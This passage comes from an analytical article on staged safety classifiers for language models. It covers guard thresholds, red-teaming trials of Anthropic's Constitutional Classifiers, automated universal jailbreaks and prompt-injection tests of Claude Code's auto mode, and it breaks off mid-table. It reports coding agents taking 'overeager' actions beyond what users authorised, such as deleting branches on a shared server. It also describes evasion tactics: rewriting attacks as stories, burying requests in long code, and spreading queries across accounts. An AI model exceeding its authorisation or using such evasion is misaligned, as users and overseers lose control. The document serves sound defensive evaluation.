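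The "risk" in this guarantee is the probability of harm that the guard model assigns to a response, and no human judged whether the responses were harmful. If the guard cannot decode a response containing encoded malware and gives it a 2% chance of being unsafe, the response adds almost nothing to the certified average, although it is harmful. Rewriting could make this worse, because the system keeps producing text until the guard approves it, which favours wording that the guard wrongly scores as safe. The certificate of Kang and colleagues is useful to the extent that the guard's scores agree with careful human labels, and an operator would have to check that agreement separately.

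### Two thresholds on a probe

Kramár and colleagues studied a staged check for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because many legitimate security questions use the same words. The first check is a probe, and the second is a Gemini language model prompted to classify the request. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini model.

The method uses labelled cases to choose the two thresholds, starting from a policy that sends every case to the language model. It sorts the cases by the probe's score, then lets the probe take over cases from the bottom of the list by passing them and from the top by flagging them. Each case the probe takes over saves one call to the language model and usually adds some error, although it removes error where the probe is right and the language model is wrong. The method keeps taking cases from either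 end, choosing those that add the least error per call saved, until spending is within the budget. If the budget falls between two pairs of thresholds, the system can pick one of the pairs at random for each request.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second check, the staged system had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, this means about 2% of cases went to Flash, if all cases cost the same. Sending 8% reduced the error further, at about a twelfth of the cost of using Flash on every case. Beyond a certain share, sending more cases made the results worse, because the probe was more accurate than Flash on the remaining cases.

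The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because the 95% intervals for error overlap for most of the staged systems. For a probe, the interval shows how much the error might change if the researchers trained another 100 probes and again kept the one that did best on validation data. The researchers also drew the curve of cost against error using the test data, so its lowest point may be partly due to luck. They consider this a small problem because only one setting varies along the curve.

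### How the weights set the miss rate

"Test error" here is a weighted average of error rates on different sets of prompts. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. In the example service, a percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 times as many requests as a percentage point of misses, so one miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic. This is the same ratio as the $10,000 loss and $1 refusal in the earlier cost formula.

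This ratio depends on the base rate. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, a percentage point of misses would be 100 requests, and with the same weights one miss would count only as much as about 100 false alarms. An operator who copies the weights to a service with more attacks would therefore be counting each missed attack as much less serious.

Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1 but changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. With the original weight, the type of probe they eventually selected raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%. But its miss rate was 17% instead of 9% on short attacks, and 70% instead of 42% on attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. In the example service, the original weight would avoid about 49,000 false alarms a day and let through about eight more harmful requests a day if all harmful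 requests were short attacks, or 27 more if all were rewritten as stories.

### Long prompts and rewritten attacks

The test data differed from the training data on purpose, so the results also show how error rates change when traffic does. The table compares the selected probe with Flash and with a simple linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt:

| Test set | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
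|---|---|---|---|
| *Miss rate* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| *False alarm rate* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
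| Harmless short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The long attacks place a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of computer code. The linear probe missed nearly all of these attacks because it averages across all tokens, which dilutes the request. If 90 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they contribute only one ten-thousandth of the average. The selected probe averages each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so the surrounding code cannot dilute the request.

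But taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts, because they have more chances to contain a high score by accident. One design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers could have trained their probes on long prompts instead, which worked about as well in their tests but took 22 times the resources.

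Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful. The rewritten attacks were harder for both checks to catch, and the selected probe missed them about five times as often as short attacks. If an operator certified the probe's threshold using only short attacks, the guarantee would be valid for those attacks but would not cover the rewritten ones.

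### Escalating within a single probe

A staged check can use a single probe instead of a separate language model, as *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) shows. The probe starts with an ordinary linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's activations. A second term accounts for pairs of activations, a third for groups of three, and so on up to five. The researchers train the terms in order and freeze the earlier ones, so the probe can give a usable score after any term. It stops as soon as the estimated probability of harm is close enough to zero or one.

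Each extra term takes about 64 times as much compute as the linear probe, which is still very little compared with running a language model. Average compute stays low only if few prompts need the extra terms. If 1% of prompts go on to the second term and then stop, the average rises by 64%. On WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, Oldfield and colleagues found that stopping early often gave about the same accuracy as using all five terms, while using only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe.

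However, the full probe's F1 score was only 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points higher than the linear probe's across four language models. The choice of evaluation data had a much larger effect. The linear probe's F1 score was between 95% and 98% on held-out prompts from the training set, but between 83% and 88% on the dataset's separate test set. An operator who set a threshold using the held-out prompts would expect considerably better results than the probe achieved on the test set, even though both sets of prompts come from the same dataset.

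The stopping rule also needs care when harm is rare. Oldfield and colleagues centre their escalation band on a score of 0.5. For a probe trained on data that is half harmful, the two thresholds calculated in the theory section correspond to scores of about 0.12 and 0.99. The operator should pass requests that score below the lower threshold, block those above the upper one and check the rest.

A band from 0.3 to 0.7 is wrong at both ends. It passes a request with a score of 0.2, which is worth checking further, and blocks a request with a score of 0.8, although only about 40 in a million such requests are harmful. Widening the band to 0.12 to 0.88 corrects the lower end but still blocks too many requests at the upper end. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing each threshold separately, according to the errors it causes.

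### When the first check is confidently wrong

Even a well-placed band helps only if the first check is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this with classifiers that can run on ordinary processors. These classifiers use the frequencies of particular words and short strings of characters, not a language model. One of them is a support vector machine, and the cheapest transformer guard in the study costs 45 times as much per request.

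The researchers combined nine public collections of jailbreaks, with about 43,500 prompts after removing duplicates. When they split the prompts at random into training and test sets, the best lightweight classifier came within one percentage point of the F1 score of a guard based on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. When they trained the classifiers on four collections and tested them on the other five, every lightweight classifier's F1 score fell below 43%. The classifiers labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence, so those attacks never reached the next check.

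An attack with none of the words that the classifier learned to associate with jailbreaks looks like an ordinary request. It may score 0.01, far below any sensible band. A threshold low enough to catch it would also escalate a large share of harmless traffic, so Majhi and colleagues argue that tuning the threshold is not enough.

GuardChain, a staged system, first checks prompts for fixed text patterns, then runs a lightweight classifier, and finally uses Mamba, a compact neural network with 130 million parameters. On familiar kinds of attack, the lightweight classifier settled 80% of prompts with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, sending 20% of prompts to Mamba raised the system's F1 score from 43.5% to 57.3%. That is still poor, and well below the 96% that Mamba alone scored on familiar attacks.

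The more compute-intensive guard did not always do better. On prompts disguised with digits in place of letters, misspelled words and invisible characters, the best lightweight classifier's F1 score was more than 26 percentage points above the Gemma guard's. On familiar attacks, Mamba and a lightweight classifier shared only 23% of errors. Two checks with such different weaknesses can correct many of each other's mistakes, but only if something triggers the system to run both on the same request.

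### Whether reasoning makes a better second check

A second check can cost more because it uses a larger model or because it reasons before answering. Kramár and colleagues compared Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that they allowed to reason briefly. Staged systems had a lower error with Flash than with Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

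Pro flagged requests less often than Flash. It missed 16% of short attacks, compared with 9% for Flash, but wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless short security questions, compared with 14%. Anthropic saw a similar tradeoff in Claude Code's auto mode, where adding a reasoning step greatly reduced false alarms but increased misses. The Gemini comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in other ways. But it does show that a more expensive second check does not always miss fewer attacks.

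Guard models can also get good results without reasoning. In the experiments by Jawad and colleagues, the guard models could write at most five tokens, enough only for a verdict, and the best certified prompts still matched a dedicated classifier. Reasoning can also make the scores cluster at zero and one, the disadvantage described earlier. Operators classifying single prompts therefore have good reason to try a one-word verdict first and add reasoning only if it improves results on their own data.

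### What a fixed test set cannot show

Test sets are too small to measure the very low error rates that a large service needs. One of the Gemini probes raised no false alarms on 812 ordinary long prompts. That result shows only that its false alarm rate on such prompts is below about 0.37%, with 95% confidence. A rate just under that limit would mean up to about 37,000 false alarms in 10 million requests.

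How hard attacks are to stop also depends on the effort put into them. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to improve their attacking model's instructions, and the share of its attempts that got past both the monitor and the protected model rose from 20% to 26%. The monitor and the harmful requests had not changed, but a miss rate measured with the first set of attacks would have been out of date after the search.

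Real attackers can also try again. Jawad and colleagues took 30 attacks from BIPIA, prepared many variants of each and counted an attack as successful if the guard allowed any variant. With one prompt from an ordinary optimiser, the guard had missed 37% of attacks in the standard test, but it allowed 80% of the 30 attacks within 40 attempts. With the prompt that CRISP had certified at a 10% limit, it allowed at most two of the 30 (7%) within 100 attempts.

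That result is encouraging, but the certificate does not cover repeated attempts, and with only 30 attacks the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The prompt's strictness probably helped too, since it blocked 42% of harmless inputs with the same guard model. Every guard also faced the same variants, prepared in advance, so the test does not include an attacker who adapts each attempt to the previous refusal.

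## Attack trials: staged checks against people trying to defeat them

An attacker who sees how a check responds can turn a 1% miss rate into almost certain success. Suppose harmful requests come in 100 styles of wording, all equally common in the labelled data used to set the threshold. The check always catches 99 of the styles and always misses the other, so its miss rate is 1%. An attacker who tries the styles in turn finds the one that works after about 50 attempts on average, and can then keep using it. Out of 1,000 requests in total, about 950 get through. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being missed, the miss rate on the labelled data would be the same, but only about ten would get through.

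The attacker chooses each request after seeing what happened to the previous ones, so the requests are no longer exchangeable with the labelled data and the guarantee fails. In the example service with 100 harmful requests a day, an attacker who gets 50 more past the checks this way raises the miss rate from 1% to 34%.

An operator can make it harder for misses to concentrate by setting a separate limit for each kind of case. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for the fields that an agent fills in when it calls a tool, controlling risk separately for each role a field can have. But the guarantee assumes that fields with the same role are exchangeable, and an attacker can still look for a weak spot within a role.

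### What a guarantee against attackers requires

Ray proves a guarantee for agents that holds under attack, as long as the attacker can raise the check's miss rate by no more than a known amount. The earlier example had a 1% limit on unsafe tasks and 20 actions per task, so each action had a limit of 0.05%. If an attacker can add at most 0.02 percentage points to the miss rate per action, the operator sets the threshold for a limit of 0.03% instead. Setting that threshold takes at least 3,333 labelled harmful actions, compared with 1,999 without an attacker. If the attacker can add 5 points per action, the bound on unsafe tasks is 1% + 20 × 5%, which is over 100%, so it is useless.

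It is hard to find out how much an attacker can add. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, risk control against an attacker requires knowing the worst loss the attacker could cause by changing each labelled case. For text, the number of possible changes is enormous. If an attacker can replace each of 20 words with any of five alternatives, a single request has about 3.7 quadrillion versions, and real attackers can also rewrite the whole request.

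### How Anthropic's staged check works

Developers therefore rely on red-teaming, in which they test a safeguard by paying or inviting people to try to defeat it. The most detailed public trials of a staged check are those of Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026. The classifiers learn from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. In these trials, the rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

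The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In further testing, attackers could still get past it with prompts and responses that looked harmless separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt and repeats its check as the model writes. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to make a two-stage cascade, and later replaced that smaller classifier with a probe.

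In the final system, the probe scores every exchange using the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores as log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives an exchange a 90% chance of being harmful and the classifier gives it 20%, the log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. Their weighted sum is 0.58, which corresponds to a probability of about 64%. An attacker who fools only the classifier may therefore still fail, but if the probe's score is low enough, the classifier never runs.

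Training the probe was difficult because each label applied to a whole exchange, while the probe had to score a response as the model wrote it. Many harmful exchanges begin with openings that also occur in harmless ones, so ordinary training would push the probe to give these openings middling scores. The researchers gave the highest-scoring parts of each exchange the most weight in training, so the probe could give a harmless opening a low score without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens to keep one stray token from triggering a refusal.

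On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as few as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, probably because their errors overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for combining them on the test data, which can inflate results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

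### How the researchers set the thresholds

None of the thresholds came from risk control. For the first-generation design and the exchange classifier, the researchers chose thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They set the threshold for the cascade's second stage the same way, as if that stage ran alone. For the cascade's first stage, they chose a threshold that flagged the "vast majority" of attacks from earlier red-teaming. For the final system, they report the share of traffic the probe escalates but not its threshold.

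Fixing the refusal rate on ordinary conversations makes the burden on users predictable, but the miss rate then depends on how well the classifier detects attacks. Certifying a miss rate on old attacks would not have guaranteed that rate in the next trial, because the testers were looking for new attacks.

### Compute and refusals

The table compares the four systems, with the compute of the first-generation design set to 100:

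| System | Relative compute | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reported costs of the two-stage cascade are nearly consistent. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, it accounts for 77% of spending, as calculated earlier, and staging should cut costs by a factor of 2.3. The newer second-stage classifier had already cut them by a factor of 3, so the total saving over the exchange classifier should be a factor of about 7, but the researchers report 5.4. Rounding may explain the gap, since a first stage that cost 43% as much as the second and escalated 13% of traffic would match both the 77% and the 5.4. In that case, the newer classifier and its software saved more than staging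 did.

In the final system, the probe accounted for most of the compute saved. The second stage would use about 50 on the table's compute scale if it ran on all traffic. It runs on only 5.5%, so it uses about 2.75 of the total 3.5. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The 5.5% escalation rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the results. The system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. At these rates, the example service would escalate 550,000 requests a day and refuse 5,000, fewer than one in 100 of those escalated. The deployment gave good measurements of costs and refusals, but not of how many harmful requests the system missed.

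Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation, which refused 0.38% of traffic when Anthropic first tested it. But the researchers' later version of that first-generation design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refused more requests than either the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade.

### One vulnerability compared with thirteen

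In the trials, testers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about dangerous weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six of them. Language models graded the answers, and an answer had to score at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The last column gives exact 95% Poisson intervals, calculated from the published counts. Each is a range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count:

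| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four. It has the lowest vulnerability rate, but its interval overlaps with all the others and covers most of the first-generation design's interval. At the first-generation rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding just one in the final system is only mildly surprising. Intervals can overlap even when two rates differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. If the final system and the first-generation design were equally robust,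 the final system would do this well or better about 15% of the time, given 14 vulnerabilities between them. In the same comparison with the two-stage cascade, it would do so about half the time.

There is better evidence that reading prompts and responses together helps. The three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the one that doesn't. If reading them together made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 4.5% of the time.

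Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat attempts as independent. A tester may spend thousands of attempts improving one idea, and testers who share ideas may fail or succeed together. The trials also differed in ways that could affect the counts. For the last two systems, the researchers gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for less general attacks. The sample questions probably made testers more effective, while the lower rewards may have discouraged them from submitting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions. The systems protected different models too, although the researchers think this made little difference.

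The rate per thousand attempts counts each successful strategy once, however many harmful requests it could get through, so it is also not a miss rate. A system with one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts may miss nearly every harmful request from the person who found it.

### Discovery times and universal attacks

Defenders of the final system can cite two other results. Testers took 30 hours to find its only vulnerability, longer than the quickest discovery for any of the other systems. They found no universal jailbreak (here, a strategy that worked on all eight questions) in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. They had found four against the first-generation design, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

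These results agree with the vulnerability rate, but they add less evidence than they may seem to, because the quickest of many discoveries is usually quicker than a single one. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average, even if every system were equally hard to break. Cunningham and colleagues treat the vulnerability rate as their main measure because the others depend more on the amount of red-teaming.

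The absence of a universal jailbreak has a similar weakness. At the first-generation rate of four in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce none about 32% of the time. Finding none in 1,736 hours is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with testers of this kind finding one every 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Results for the two-stage cascade depended heavily on who attacked it. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Extending the bounty trial might never have revealed these jailbreaks, because more attempts by the same kind of tester narrow the confidence interval only for that kind of tester.

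Later tests confirmed that automation matters. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330, using some 660,000 queries. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that the same attack got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier.

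Many jailbreaks make a model less capable, so even a successful attacker may get poor answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two earlier attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports a loss of less than 5% with the automated attack, so defenders can't count on poor answers to limit the harm from it.

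The $330 covers only running the attack. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, who would find it much harder to develop such an attack. But if someone publishes or sells a working version, other attackers can skip that work.

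### What red-teaming can support

Red-teaming can show how much effort an attack took for people with particular skills, tools and incentives. An operator can then ask whether the attackers it worries about are more skilled, better equipped or more strongly motivated. The final system's trial is fairly good evidence that people attracted by a $35,000 reward, working mostly by hand, rarely find a serious vulnerability within a few dozen hours. It provides little evidence about a well-funded group for whom a working attack is worth millions.

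Some evaluators now report this effort directly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by UK AISI in which the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, though the testers still broke every system they tried. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

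The $14,000 cost estimate is based on FAR.AI's use of about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, explains that the group deliberately did not run the hardest possible test, which would let attackers adapt each attempt to the last refusal. A better way of searching for jailbreaks might therefore cost much less.

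Developers can also fix a vulnerability once they know about it. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic says that full robustness is probably impossible for any model.

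Counting vulnerabilities also gives a minor bypass the same weight as a dangerous one if both pass the same test. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that considers how far an attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it.

If an operator expects some attacks to succeed, how quickly it notices them matters as much as how long attackers take to find them. An attacker who gets 50 harmful requests a day past a check will get 1,000 through if the operator takes 20 days to notice, and 100 if it takes two. UK AISI recommends monitoring patterns across many interactions, because a search that takes 660,000 queries is much easier to notice than any single query. In its test of a similar OpenAI classifier, the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects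 OpenAI would probably ban an ordinary account after repeated flags. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that adds to the cost of the attack.

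## Deployed systems: what companies report from live use

A company that runs a safety check on live traffic can easily measure how often the check interrupts people and how much computing it uses, but those measurements don't include what the check misses. Published error rates for deployed systems therefore come mostly from separate tests, and their value depends on how the company chose the test cases.

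### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Auto mode replaces most of these questions with automated checks, and how much checking an action gets depends on its type. The agent can read files and search text without a check, because these actions can't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo the changes. Shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and calls to outside services go to a classifier, unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them.

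Sorting actions by type adds almost no overhead, but a dangerous action of an exempt type gets no check. For example, a rule that allows any Python script would let the agent do nearly anything by writing one. Anthropic suspends such broad rules in auto mode, though it acknowledges that its list of them can't be complete.

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version. Its instructions for the one-token verdict are to block when in doubt. The reasoning step uses the same model and the same text with a new final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first pass. The second pass needs little computation beyond the reasoning itself.

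The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the agent's arguments and any instructions hidden in web pages from influencing the classifier's decision. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. When Anthropic included everything, the results got worse. Showing only the commands gave the fewest misses, but the classifier blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

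### What the reasoning step gains and loses

Anthropic measured false alarms on its own employees' use of Claude Code, and misses on two other sets of actions. One set contains real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one such incident, an agent asked to clean up old branches of a codebase tried to delete branches on the shared server. The other set contains artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, many of them disguised.

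| Test | One-token check alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

By these figures, the reasoning step still blocks about 40 of the 850 harmless actions that the one-token check flagged, or 4.7%, compared with the 1% assumed for the second check in the example service. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the one-token check caught.

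Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. If 1 in 10,000 actions is overeager, then for every 10,000 actions the reasoning step prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through an extra 0.1 overeager actions. The step is worth having unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 100 actions is overeager, that threshold falls to about 80 times.

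A false alarm causes fairly little disruption here, because the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way to do the task. But with the one-token check alone, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, and the agent would have to stop and ask the user. Adding reasoning would raise that average to about 5,000 actions.

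### How much 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. The exact 95% interval for nine out of 52 runs from 8% to 30%, so the true rate could be one in twelve or nearly one in three. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side would take about 1,350 such actions. (The 6.6% for the one-token check is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Repeating a test on the same cases doesn't make the sample of cases any larger.)

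The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the one-token check and compare designs, so auto mode may do worse on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Users who habitually give vague instructions could therefore see a much higher miss rate than those who spell out what the agent may do.

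### Attack tests on auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two outside tests that preceded the change.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

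The unseen attacks are the better test, because a developer can always block examples it has studied. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it now misses nearly 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attacks there were, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 7%.

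Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

If each scenario is counted once, the absence of any successful attack puts the true success rate for any one of these models below 4.1%, with 95% confidence. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to 0.42%, but the ten attempts at each scenario are far from independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. The 4.1% limit also applies only to attacks like these, which the testers had optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could optimise against auto mode itself.

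The test also gives little evidence about what auto mode adds, because the same models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With no permission checks, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, which works out to two in 2,160 attempts. If auto mode made no difference, both successes would still occur in the runs without checks about a quarter of the time.

An effect is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. When Codex had full access, 19% of attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded. With automatic review switched on, 5.8% did, a reduction of more than two-thirds. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of the review mode.

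### Blocks and harms in real sessions

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, have included a block since mid-May 2026, and presents this as a sign that auto mode is effective. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

Anthropic had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure what fraction of dangerous actions got through. People who choose auto mode may also give the agent different work. In a controlled study of human approvers,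 where the dangerous commands were known in advance, auto mode missed 11% of them.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

When an action is blocked in Claude Code, the agent has to find another approach. A flagged request to Claude Fable 5 usually goes to a weaker model instead, so Anthropic could tolerate flagging far more harmless requests than if it refused every request it flagged.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to pass only requests that looked clearly safe. They therefore also catch some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it wider than for any earlier model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. Constitutional Classifiers++ refused 0.05% of requests, but the two figures aren't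 directly comparable because one session can contain many requests.

In cybersecurity, the margin mostly covers work that defenders do more often than attackers. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. It aims to allow ordinary tasks, such as debugging. Low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, falls between the blocked and allowed categories, and the classifiers block a large fraction of it to catch more high-risk requests.

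The margin also limits what a minor jailbreak can achieve, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported was of this kind. Fable 5 found software vulnerabilities and wrote code to demonstrate one of them, but every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A universal jailbreak would cross the whole margin, however wide it was.

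### Whether the boundary moved or the classifier improved

At launch, the safety margin for biology was so wide that Fable 5 answered almost no questions on the subject. Anthropic replaced the classifier in August 2026 and reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 can now explain lab results or symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

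An operator can cut fallbacks by raising the existing classifier's threshold or by switching to a better classifier. Suppose 100,000 biology requests a day fall back, and ten of them are harmful. Raising the threshold might reduce the total to 15,000 but let four of the ten harmful requests through, while a better classifier might reduce it to 15,000 and still catch all ten. Fallbacks drop by 85% either way, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the percentage.

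Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. It says that the boundary moved and that the classifier now distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions better. Both claims are plausible, because exempting everyday health questions moves the boundary by design, and following more detailed rules requires finer distinctions. But Anthropic's only assurance about misses is that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

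To test whether the new classifier is better, Anthropic could raise the old one's threshold until it also produced 85% fewer fallbacks, then measure how many of the same harmful requests each one misses. If the new classifier missed fewer, it would be a real improvement rather than just the equivalent of a higher threshold. The test set should include weapons questions disguised as a patient's questions about symptoms, because the new rules are most permissive there.

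### Which model answers now

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The table combines the current rules from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. It shows which model may answer a flagged request:

| Model chosen by the user | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building advanced language models |
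|---|---|---|---|
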